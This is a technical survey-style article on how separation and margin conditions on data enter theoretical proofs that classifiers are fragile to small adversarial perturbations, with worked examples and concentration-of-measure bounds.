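# Margin and separation conditions on data in proofs that learned classifiers are fragile

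## Classifiers, small perturbations and the distance between classes

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many neural networks that label ordinary photographs accurately will mislabel a photograph after someone alters it by an amount too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. To prove that this fragility comes from how a classifier was learned, theorists assume a separation condition, which requires any two inputs with different labels to lie at least a fixed distance apart. This rules out ambiguous tasks, in which cats shade into dogs so gradually that a tiny change really does turn one into the other.

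*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the weakness in deep networks. The researchers had expected a network that does well on new images to withstand small changes, because a small change cannot alter what the object is. To test this, they picked a wrong label and used an optimiser to search for the image nearest the original that the network gave that label. For every network and every image they tried, they found such an image that was close to the original and hard to distinguish from it. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

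A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got the same effect in a single step. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image network, gave to a photograph by changing each pixel by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. This is puzzling because, as they stated, a classifier should give the same label to two inputs whose difference the camera or file format would discard, provided that the classes are well separated.

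The puzzle persists with newer networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as a paradox in its background to attacks on models that combine vision and language, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with pairs of inputs that look identical but receive different labels. Yet the classes in standard image collections seem to be far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured distances between classes that were several times the size of a typical attack.

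### Inputs, norms and robust error

An input with d coordinates is a point in d-dimensional space. Images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, for example, are grey and 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. A data distribution assigns probabilities to labelled inputs, and its support is the set of inputs it can produce. A learner receives only a sample, which is a finite number n of labelled inputs drawn from the distribution. Proofs that assume a separation condition usually also assume deterministic labels, meaning that each input in the support has exactly one correct label.

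Papers commonly measure a change to an input in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. Changing one pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 still gives 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 2.8 in ℓ2, because the square root of 784 is 28. Comparing distances without accounting for the norm can therefore introduce an error of up to a factor of √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

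A small ℓ∞ change can also have a larger effect in high dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear unit, which multiplies each of d coordinates by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, an adversary who moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·d. The shift grows in proportion to d, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25, which people could still read.

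The attack radius ε is the largest change that the adversary may make, in a stated norm. The robust error of a classifier g at radius ε is

Pr over (x, y) of [ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has g(x′) ≠ y ].

At ε = 0, robust error is the ordinary error. Yang and colleagues work with the complement of robust error, which they call astuteness. This is the probability that g gives the right label everywhere within the radius. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) separate two ways an example can count towards robust error. Either the classifier mislabels the example itself, or it labels the example correctly but its output changes somewhere within the radius.

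Because the definition requires only that some change cause an error, a network can tolerate almost every change of a given length and still have a robust error of 100% at that length. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network that had 1.64% test error. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, about 1.6 in ℓ2, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as long, caused no errors.

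### The gap between classes

The gap of a distribution is the smallest distance between two inputs in its support that have different labels. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if the supports of any two classes lie at least 2r apart. The largest such r is half the gap, or the half-gap. Some authors instead use "separation" for the full gap, which doubles every number. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affects robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) found no standard way to measure separation on concrete datasets. The gap of a sample is never smaller than the gap of the distribution, but it may be larger because the sample can miss the closest pair in the support.

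An example in the plane shows what r-separation does and does not determine. Class A occupies the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), class B occupies the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the two classes are equally likely. The gap between the classes is 1, so the half-gap is 0.5.

If the decision boundary is the vertical line halfway between the segments, with label A to its left and label B to its right, the ordinary error is zero. An adversary must move a point at least 0.5 to reach the line, so the robust error is also zero at every radius below 0.5. No classifier can have zero robust error on both classes at a radius above 0.5, because the adversary can then move a point from A and a point from B to the same place in the middle, which can have only one label.

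If the line is moved left until it is 0.01 from segment A, the ordinary error is still zero, and the two classifiers would score the same on a test set of any size. But at a radius of 0.02 the adversary can push every point of A across the line, so the robust error is 50%. The robust error rises to 100% at the same radius if the boundary instead zigzags between the segments, with its tips 0.01 short of each segment and spaced 0.01 apart along it. Every point of both classes is then within about 0.011 of a tip, yet the ordinary error is still zero.

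The zigzag is a fragile classifier because it is accurate on ordinary inputs but has high robust error at a radius far below the half-gap. Accuracy constrains a classifier only on the support, which excludes the whole strip between the segments. The good boundary in the middle illustrates a general result. Yang and colleagues prove that every r-separated distribution has a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust up to r, though this does not guarantee that training finds one.

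The gap is also a worst-case number, so one close pair of points with different labels determines it for the whole distribution. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and lie 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) have different labels and lie 1.1 apart. The half-gap is therefore 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is as robust as the half-gap requires, but it passes 0.1 from the lower right-hand point when it could have been 0.55 away. They conclude that robustness should adapt to the local distance between classes. Most of the theory still uses a single r, which is simpler and requires less robustness where the classes are further apart.

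### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Robust error as defined above compares the output on the altered input with the true label of the original, but other papers use different comparisons. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature into three types. Below, h is the classifier, c is the function that gives true labels, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one.

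| Name | x′ is an adversarial example if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

Each definition compares h(x′) with one of three labels, h(x), c(x) or c(x′). If the classifier is right about the original, then h(x) = c(x). If the perturbation does not change the true label, then c(x) = c(x′). When both hold, the three labels are the same and the definitions coincide. Diochnos and colleagues call these assumptions initial correctness and truth proximity.

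Initial correctness fails on a few inputs for any real classifier, but the effect is limited. Given truth proximity, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree exactly, and prediction change can differ from them only on inputs the classifier already got wrong. The probabilities under the three definitions therefore differ by at most the classifier's ordinary error rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) also treats the definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes.

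Separation between classes gives truth proximity once a convention assigns labels to points outside the support. An altered input usually falls there, and the distribution specifies no label for it. For this reason, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition typically unmeasurable and adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Chowdhury and Urner instead give each outside point the label of the nearest class. Suppose the classes are r-separated and the adversary moves x to x′, a distance ε less than r. Then x′ is within ε of its original class and at least 2r − ε, which is more than r, from every other class, so the original class is still the nearest and the label does not change.

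That label is based on geometry, and a person might disagree with it. Suppose every image in a dataset is pure black and white, with each pixel either 0 or 1. Any two different images are then exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the half-gap is 0.5. An ℓ∞ change of 0.499 can turn a 7 into a rectangle of almost uniform grey, which would still be labelled a 7 under the convention. Such disagreement is unlikely for the changes in most attack experiments, which people can barely see.

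Without separation, the definitions can give very different results, as an example from Diochnos and colleagues shows. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The true label is 1 when certain positions all contain a one. Suppose the true rule checks 5 positions, while the learned rule checks those 5 and 95 others. The two rules disagree on only about 3% of strings. By their formulas, an adversary needs to flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, which makes the rule look very robust, but at most 6 on average to reach a string that the rule gets wrong. A single flipped bit can change the true label here, so the gap between the classes is as small as it can be and truth proximity fails.

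The definitions differ most for a perfect classifier. It has no error region, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples at any radius. Under either of the other definitions, it may have many if inputs near its boundary are common. This difference matters for impossibility proofs, only some of which apply to perfect classifiers.

### Two meanings of "margin"

Separation is a property of the data, whereas a margin also depends on the classifier. The input-space margin, one of two meanings of the word, is the distance from an example to the decision boundary, as defined in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024). For a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the label, the survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) gives this distance as |f(x)|/‖w‖. If an example is correctly labelled, no change shorter than this distance can make the classifier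 mislabel it.

The parameter-space margin measures how confidently a network fits its training examples relative to the size of its weights. It is the smallest output on the correct side over all the examples, divided by the norm of the vector of all weights and biases. In networks with several layers, the norm is raised to a suitable power so that multiplying all the parameters by a constant doesn't change the margin.

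The input-space margin and the parameter-space margin can differ even for a single neuron with one input. Let f(x) = wx + b, with one negative example at −1 and one positive example at 99, so the half-gap is 50. With w = 0.02 and b = −0.98, the outputs are −1 and 1, and the boundary is at 49, midway between the examples. The input-space margin is 50, the best possible. The parameters have length about 0.98, which gives a parameter-space margin of about 1.02. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the outputs are −1 and 49. The parameter length falls to about 0.71, and the parameter-space margin rises to about 1.41. But the boundary is now at 1, so a change of just over 2 flips the label of the negative example. Placing the boundary in the middle takes a large bias, which reduces the parameter-space margin by adding to the length of the parameters. Without a bias term, the two margins of a linear neuron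 would be equal.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) cites a known result that the parameter-space margin is a lower bound on ℓ2 robustness for fully connected networks. The neuron satisfies this bound, since 50 exceeds 1.02 and 2 exceeds 1.41, but robustness can be well above it. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) show that in networks with one hidden layer, a preference for a large parameter-space margin can lead training to fragile solutions even when robust ones exist.

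Several kinds of evidence bear on whether, and why, training on separated data produces fragile classifiers. Some proofs cover every possible classifier on a given type of distribution, others analyze gradient training on a particular arrangement of examples, and others attribute fragility to limited data, small networks, computational difficulty or wrong labels. In controlled experiments, researchers set the separation or the dimension and record how robustness changes, which is hard to do with photographs. Measurements of real datasets test whether the assumed gap between classes exists, though only in samples. Attacks on trained networks show how the classifiers people use respond to perturbations smaller than that gap, but usually don't show why.

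## What separation guarantees and which distributions it excludes

Fragility is evidence against a training method only if a robust classifier exists for the task. The separation condition determines whether one exists. Some classifier has zero robust error at attack radius ε if the classes lie more than 2ε apart, and none does if they lie less than 2ε apart. Both proofs are short and hold in any norm.

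### Why robustness needs a gap

Suppose an input x with label +1 and an input z with label −1 satisfy ‖x − z‖ < 2ε. As with the two segments, an adversary can move either one to their midpoint. A classifier assigns the midpoint only one label, so no classifier can be robust at both x and z.

Every classifier has robust error above zero, even though the single pair x and z may have probability zero. Because the distance between x and z is strictly below 2ε, their midpoint is also within ε of every input close enough to either point. Every classifier therefore fails either on all the positive inputs near x or on all the negative inputs near z. These inputs have positive probability because x and z belong to the support.

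Pairing nearby points from opposite classes also gives a lower bound on robust error. Suppose the two classes are equally likely, and a share q of the positive class can be matched with an equal share of the negative class so that partners lie at most 2ε apart. Every classifier then makes at least one error per pair, so its robust error is at least q/2. Finding the best matching is a problem in optimal transport, which studies the most efficient ways to move one distribution onto another. Xiong and colleagues report that Bhagoji and co-authors used optimal transport to compute lower bounds on robust error, and that these bounds fall as the classes move apart.

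Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, call separation necessary for a robust classifier to exist. This is true if "robust" means zero robust error. If a classifier may fail on 1% of inputs, a suitable one can exist even when some inputs with different labels are close together.

### Why a gap is enough

Yang and colleagues prove the other direction by constructing a classifier. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be the supports of the two classes, and let dist(x, S) be the distance from x to the nearest point of a set S. They define

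f(x) = (dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)) / 2r

and label x by the sign of f(x). On a positive input, the distance to X⁺ is zero and the distance to X⁻ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. By the same reasoning, f is at most −1 on a negative input. The classifier is therefore right on every input in the support.

The sign of f picks the nearer class, the same rule that Chowdhury and Urner apply to inputs outside the support. Yang and colleagues show that this rule is robust by bounding how fast f can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. By the triangle inequality, moving x by ε changes its distance to any set by at most ε. The numerator of f therefore changes by at most 2ε and f itself by at most ε/r, so f is 1/r-Lipschitz. If ε is less than r, f changes by less than 1, so it cannot reach zero from a starting value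 of at least 1 or at most −1, and the label stays correct. The guarantee covers only radii below r, because at exactly r two inputs from different classes that are 2r apart can both reach their midpoint, where f is zero.

In the earlier example of two vertical segments 1 apart, r is 0.5, and f falls from 1 to −1 across the strip between them with a slope of 2, which equals 1/r. The zigzag boundary came within 0.01 of each segment. A function that equals 1 on a segment and changes sign 0.01 away must have a slope of at least 100, even if it classifies every point on both segments correctly.

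Li and colleagues use a variant of f that divides by dist(x, X⁺) + dist(x, X⁻) instead of 2r. The variant has the same sign as f everywhere and its slope is still at most 1/r, but it equals 1 on the positive class and −1 on the negative class.

Computing f requires the full supports, but a learner has only a sample. The obvious substitute is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Yang and colleagues point out that it differs from their classifier on any finite sample. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) had already noted in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* that its output is constant around each training example, up to half the smallest distance between training examples of different classes, but this protects only the training examples.

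Suppose the sample from the two segments contains only (0, 0) from class A and (1, 1) from class B. These points lie √2 apart, so the nearest-neighbour classifier is robust at both up to about 0.71 in ℓ2, which is more than half the distance between the segments, 0.5. Its boundary is the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which touches one end of each segment. The ordinary error is still zero, but at a radius of 0.1 an adversary can push the top 14% of segment A and the bottom 14% of segment B across the diagonal.

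A nearest-neighbor classifier can be made robust to small changes with enough training data. Suppose that different classes are at least 2r apart and that every input in the support lies within s of a training example of its own class. Moving an input by ε leaves it at most ε + s from an example of its own class and at least 2r − ε from every example of another, so it keeps its label as long as ε is below r − s/2. But covering a d-dimensional cube of side 1 to within s in ℓ∞ takes at least (1/(2s))^d examples. For s = 0.1 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this is about 10^548. Data that occupy a small part of the cube need fewer.

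### What the condition rules out

Overlapping classes have a gap of zero. Suppose positive inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and negative inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. Both supports are the whole real line. The best classifier, the sign of x, is wrong on 16% of inputs. At ε = 0.5 its robust error is 31%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

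Random labels at a single input have the same effect. If an input has label +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, it belongs to the supports of both classes, and every classifier gets it wrong at least 30% of the time.

Separation also excludes any continuous path of possible inputs from one class to another, because such a path contains arbitrarily close inputs with different labels.

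A less obvious case is a row of equally likely inputs at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, with labels that alternate between +1 and −1. Each input has one correct label, so a perfectly accurate classifier exists. But a move of 0.01 takes any input onto a neighbour with the other label, so every perfectly accurate classifier has 100% robust error at ε = 0.01. If the row has an even number of inputs, no classifier has robust error below 50% at ε = 0.005, because the inputs split into neighbouring pairs, and whichever label a classifier gives a pair's midpoint is wrong for one of the two inputs. This fragility is trivial because no training method could have avoided it.

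The row is still r-separated for r = 0.005. Separation excludes it from a study of attacks at radius 0.01 but not at radius 0.001. The gap also depends on the choice of units, since multiplying every input by 100 raises it to 1 without making the task easier. A half-gap is therefore informative only relative to the attack radius. In high dimension, a half-gap that is large for its space can also force a class into a localized distribution, with nearly all its probability on a set of exponentially small volume.

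### A distribution that forces a trade-off

Separation also excludes the distribution behind a prominent argument that making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) draw a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p (they suggest thinking of p as 0.95) and −y otherwise. The other d − 1 features are weak, each normally distributed with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small, for example 3/√(d − 1).

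With d = 10,001, μ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51% of the time. The average of the 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

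An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2μ = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by ε against the label, which changes each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite class, so their average predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every classifier. If a classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, its robust accuracy (1 minus its robust error) is at most δp/(1 − p) for any ε of at least 2μ. With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

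The proof concerns inputs whose strong and weak features point to different labels. In clean data, this conflict occurs with probability 0.05, and the weak features are correct. A classifier with ordinary error δ can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fraction δ/0.05 of these cases. After the attack, the conflict occurs with probability 0.95, and the strong feature is correct. The classifier still follows it in at most the same fraction of cases, so they contribute at most 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ to its accuracy under attack. A classifier could also be right under attack by guessing against both kinds of feature when they agree. This doesn't raise the bound, because in clean data they agree 95% of the time and are correct when they do.

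A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, for any ε below 1. Ordinary training does not find this classifier. Tsipras and colleagues analyze a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a penalty for examples on or near the wrong side of the boundary. When μ is at least 4/√(d − 1) and p is at most 0.975, the support vector machine has more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2μ. Adversarial training, which fits the classifier to the worst perturbation of each input, makes it ignore the weak features.

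Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated. The strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign, and a normal distribution has unbounded support, so any input that can occur with one label can occur with the other. They add that the bound needs an ε of at least 2r, where r is their symbol for the mean μ, but attacks on images typically use an ε far below r. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

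The reply is right about the mathematics. No trade-off between robustness and accuracy can exist on separated data when the radius is less than half the gap between classes, and Tsipras and colleagues say that their distribution has no classifier that is both robust and very accurate. The step to images is weaker, because r is the mean of a weak feature in the artificial distribution but half the distance between the closest examples with different labels in the image measurements.

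The gap of a sample can be much larger than the gap of the distribution. In the example with 10,001 features, the mean is 0.03, but two inputs drawn independently almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one coordinate. Even a sample of a million inputs would almost certainly have an ℓ∞ gap above 3, which is 50 times the attack radius of 0.06. Yet the gap of the distribution is zero, and the trade-off holds in full, because the adversary only needs to reach a point that the other class could have produced, whether or not that point is in the sample. Large distances in a sample therefore cannot, on their own, rule out such a distribution.

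Changing p to 1 separates the classes, because the strong feature then always equals the label. The classes lie 2 apart, so the half-gap is 1, and the strong feature alone gives a perfect classifier that is robust at every ε below 1. The average of the weak features is still 99.9% accurate and still fails at ε = 0.06, but a learner that relies on it now does so when a better classifier is available. Tsipras and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained on real benchmarks might also rely on weak features even if a perfect and robust classifier exists.

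### Related conditions

Theorists also use other conditions to exclude difficult data. Some constrain distances. Conditions from statistics instead constrain how uncertain the labels are, using η(x), the probability that an input x has the label +1.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| r-separation | ‖x − z‖ ≥ 2r whenever x and z have different labels |
| Linear separability with margin m | y(w·x + b) ≥ m for every labelled input, for some number b and some w of ℓ2 length 1 |
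| Separated clusters | Every input lies within ρ of a centre with its label, and centres with different labels are at least 2ρ + 2r apart |
| Separation except on probability β | r-separation holds after removing inputs with total probability β |
| Boundary-distance condition | Pr(distance from X to the true boundary ≤ t) ≤ C·t^γ for every t > 0 |
| Massart condition | η(x) ≥ (1 + h)/2 or η(x) ≤ (1 − h)/2 for every x |
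| Tsybakov condition | Pr(0 < distance from η(X) to 1/2 ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0 |

Linear separability with margin m is a stronger condition than separation. It implies that the classes lie at least 2m apart in ℓ2, because w has length 1 and w·x differs by at least 2m between them. Separation doesn't imply linear separability, since two classes on concentric circles with radii 1 and 2 are 1 apart, but no straight line separates them.

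Separated clusters also imply r-separation, by the triangle inequality. The size of each cluster must be limited, because distant centres alone do not guarantee robustness. Xiong and colleagues describe a result by Richardson and Weiss that even the most accurate classifier is fragile when the two classes are normally distributed with separated means but very different variances.

Conditions that allow exceptions are weaker than separation but often just as useful. If r-separation holds after removing a set of inputs with total probability β, the function f built from the remaining inputs gives a classifier with robust error at most β at every radius below r. *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025) uses a more gradual condition, which allows inputs to come arbitrarily close to the boundary provided that few of them do. For example, if x is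 uniform between −1 and 1 and its label is its sign, the gap between the classes is zero, but the probability of lying within t of the boundary is only t. The correct classifier therefore has a robust error of 1% at ε = 0.01.

The Massart and Tsybakov conditions are used instead to prove that a learner needs less data. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) states the Massart condition as |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h. With h = 0.8, the likelier label of each input has a probability of at least 90%, and with h = 1 there is no label noise. Suppose a family of classifiers has VC dimension V, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, and the learner has n training examples. Without the condition, the learner's error above the best possible is of order √(V/n) in the worst case. With the condition and enough data, it is of order V/(nh), up to a logarithmic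 factor. For V = 100, n = 1,000,000 and h = 1, the condition reduces this error from 0.01 to 0.0001, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses the Tsybakov condition, which allows inputs with nearly random labels if they are rare enough. The exponent α sets how rare they must be. An α of 0 imposes no restriction, and an infinite α keeps η, the probability of a positive label given the input, away from 1/2 everywhere, as the Massart condition does.

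*Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification* (2011) states the condition in an equivalent form that shows more clearly why it does not control robustness. For some constants c > 0 and κ ≥ 1, any classifier that disagrees with the best one on a region of probability P has excess error at least c·P^κ. A low excess error therefore means that the region has low probability, but the region can still pass close to every input. The classifier with the zigzag boundary disagrees with the best one only inside the empty strip, which has probability zero.

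If the supports of the classes lie a positive distance apart, no input can have two labels, so η(x) is 0 or 1 throughout the support and the Massart condition holds with h = 1. The Tsybakov condition also holds for every α with C = 2^α, because |η(x) − 1/2| = 1/2 throughout the support.

The reverse implication fails. In the row of alternating labels, η is also 0 or 1 everywhere, so the Massart condition holds with h = 1 however small the spacing is. Neither statistical condition involves a distance between inputs, so moving the inputs until the classes almost touch would leave both conditions intact, as long as each input kept its probability and label.

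Suppose that two clusters lie far apart but label noise gives each input a 10% chance of the wrong label. The Massart condition holds with h = 0.8, but the gap is zero because every input can have either label. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, therefore assume separately that inputs whose likelier label is +1 lie at least a fixed distance from those whose likelier label is −1, and that η is bounded away from 1/2. The classifier that chooses the nearer of these two regions has an ordinary error equal to the noise rate, and attacks with a radius below half the distance between the regions do not increase that error.

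A bound on label uncertainty implies a distance if η is also smooth. Suppose η is L-Lipschitz and the Massart condition holds with some h > 0. An input that is probably positive and an input that is probably negative then differ by at least h in η, so they lie at least h/L apart. Audibert and Tsybakov treat smoothness as an assumption separate from their margin condition.

### Class boundaries of any complexity

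Separation sets a minimum distance between the classes but does not restrict how they are arranged. A construction by Li and colleagues shows how complicated a robust boundary can become even when a flat one is perfectly accurate. It uses ten points in the plane, spaced 0.1 apart horizontally. Each point can have either label, and its height is 0.501 if the label is +1 and 0.499 if the label is −1.

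Points with different labels are at least 0.1 apart, so the half-gap is at least 0.05. The horizontal line at height 0.5 classifies every point correctly, but its linear margin is only 0.001, so its robust error is 100% at ε = 0.002. A classifier that is robust at ε = 0.04 must have a boundary that passes below the positive points and above the negative ones, staying at least 0.04 from every point. If the labels alternate, that boundary crosses height 0.5 nine times.

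In d dimensions, the row becomes a grid with K^(d−1) points, where K is 1/(2r) rounded down, and the last coordinate contains the small offset. With r = 0.05 and d = 10, the grid has a billion points, and separation alone allows all their labels to be random, since the half-gap would still be at least 0.05. A flat boundary still separates the classes perfectly, but a robust boundary has to follow the pattern of labels on the grid, and Li and colleagues show that this can require a network whose size grows exponentially with d. Shi and colleagues therefore add their assumptions about smoothness and label noise.

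## Proofs for every classifier: volume in high dimensions

A gap between classes guarantees that some classifier is robust up to half the gap. Yet several well-known proofs conclude that small changes can fool every classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency in high dimensions for nearly all points to lie close to any set that holds a sizable share of the probability. The two results are compatible because these proofs assume that the classes are evenly spread, which widely separated classes cannot be.

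### Why nearly every point lies near a boundary

The unit cube is the set of inputs whose d coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, like the pixels of a grey image. The flat surface on which the coordinates average 1/2 cuts the cube in half. For a point drawn uniformly from the cube, the ℓ2 distance to this surface is the absolute difference between the sum of its coordinates and d/2, divided by √d. The sum has a standard deviation of √(d/12), so the typical distance is about 0.29 for every d.

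Distances within the cube grow with d. Two random points lie about √(d/6) apart, which is 11 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 158 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. A step of length 1 is short by comparison, but it is enough to cross the cut from more than 99.9% of points.

Isoperimetric inequalities extend this from flat cuts to boundaries of any shape. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) recounts the oldest, which is that of all shapes in the plane with a given area, a disc gains the least area when it grows outward by a small fixed distance. Similarly, when the coordinates follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half-spaces gain the least probability of all sets that start with the same probability. A half-space contains everything on one side of a flat boundary. Expanding a half-space of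 probability 1/2 by a distance t raises its probability to Φ(t), the chance that a standard normal variable is below t, and every other set with probability 1/2 grows at least as much. For t = 2.5, Φ(t) is 99.4%.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extend this result to the cube by replacing each normal coordinate z with Φ(z), which is uniform between 0 and 1. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the replacement multiplies every distance by at most 0.4. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore covers at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding set of normal variables by 2.5ε. If a set fills half of the cube, the set expanded by ε misses at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume.

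### A bound on the unit cube

Let U be the peak density of a class relative to the uniform distribution on the cube. A class that fills the whole cube evenly has U = 1, and one that fills half of it evenly has U = 2. Suppose that a classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. The points with other labels then fill at least half, and their expansion by ε covers nearly everything. A correctly labelled input that withstands every attack of size ε must lie in the small remainder, where the class can have at most U times the remaining volume as probability. For a random input from the class, Shafahi and colleagues conclude that

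Pr(misclassified or attackable within ε) ≥ 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 2 and ε = 1, 2 · exp(−π)/(2π) is about 0.0138, so the probability is at least 98.6%. The formula doesn't include the training method or d, but d determines how visible the attack is. An ℓ2 change of length 1, spread evenly, is about 0.036 per pixel on an MNIST-sized image. Over 150,528 values, it is about 0.0026 each, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit file.

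The bound covers perfect classifiers too, because it compares the label of the altered input with the true label of the original. The condition that a label cover at most half of the cube is also mild, since at least nine out of ten labels will always meet it. The theorem would not apply to a classifier that could answer "don't know" on most of the cube, but Shafahi and colleagues point out that an adversary could still push images into that region.

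The same formula holds for ℓ∞ attacks, where it is much less useful. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 1 can turn any image into any other, so only smaller radii matter, and at a radius of 0.1 with U = 2 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Some classifiers do resist attacks of this size at most points. If a classifier cuts the cube at 1/2 along a single coordinate, and each class fills its side evenly, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 reaches the cut from only 20% of points, whatever d is.

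The result is stronger for a label that covers little of the cube. With 1,000 classes, as in the ImageNet photograph collection, some label must cover at most a thousandth of the cube. If that class has U = 1,000, the sharper form of the inequality, which uses Φ directly, implies that at least 58% of its inputs are misclassified or attackable at a radius of 0.1 in either norm.

### Starting from a small error region

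Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start from the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. They use the error-region definition, so an attack succeeds only if it reaches one of these inputs. Their argument works for any distribution and any measure of distance. Let α(b) be the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least 1/2 after the set expands by a distance b. The distribution shows concentration of measure if α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

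Suppose the error region has probability e > α(b₁) for some distance b₁. Then more than half of inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If they did not, the inputs farther than b₁ from every error would form a set S with probability at least 1/2. Expanding S by b₁ would miss a probability of at most α(b₁), which is less than e, so the expansion would have to include an error. That error would lie within b₁ of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. Since the expanded error region covers more than half of inputs, expanding it by another b₂ covers all but a probability of at most α(b₂).

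For inputs uniform on the cube, the sharper inequality shows that an error region containing 1% of inputs lies within an ℓ2 distance of 0.93 from half of all inputs and within 1.86 from 99% of them, for every d. Reducing the error to one in a million only raises the distance for half of the inputs to 1.90. Better accuracy therefore gives little protection on such a distribution unless it is perfect.

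Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the argument to many other spaces, including spheres, normal distributions and random permutations. For inputs with independent coordinates, they measure an attack by how many coordinates it changes. If the inputs have 10,000 coordinates and the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, their inequality implies that changing 304 coordinates is enough to turn 99% of inputs into misclassified ones.

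### Why separated classes cannot be evenly spread

Suppose that a classifier has zero robust error at radius ε on a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. The probability in Shafahi and colleagues' bound is then zero, so U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) must be at least 1. Rearranging gives

U ≥ 2πε·exp(πε²).

Direct calculation gives a minimum U of 6.9 at ε = 0.5 and 5.3 billion at ε = 2.5. Separated classes have a robust classifier at every radius below the half-gap, so the same minimums apply to half-gaps of 0.5 and 2.5. Classes therefore cannot be both widely separated and evenly spread.

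This changes how to read the 98.6% in the example with U = 2. Two classes that each fill half of the cube evenly must touch, so an attack can move an input to a place where the other class occurs. The theorem still holds, but the attack may succeed because the task is ambiguous rather than because the classifier learned a bad boundary.

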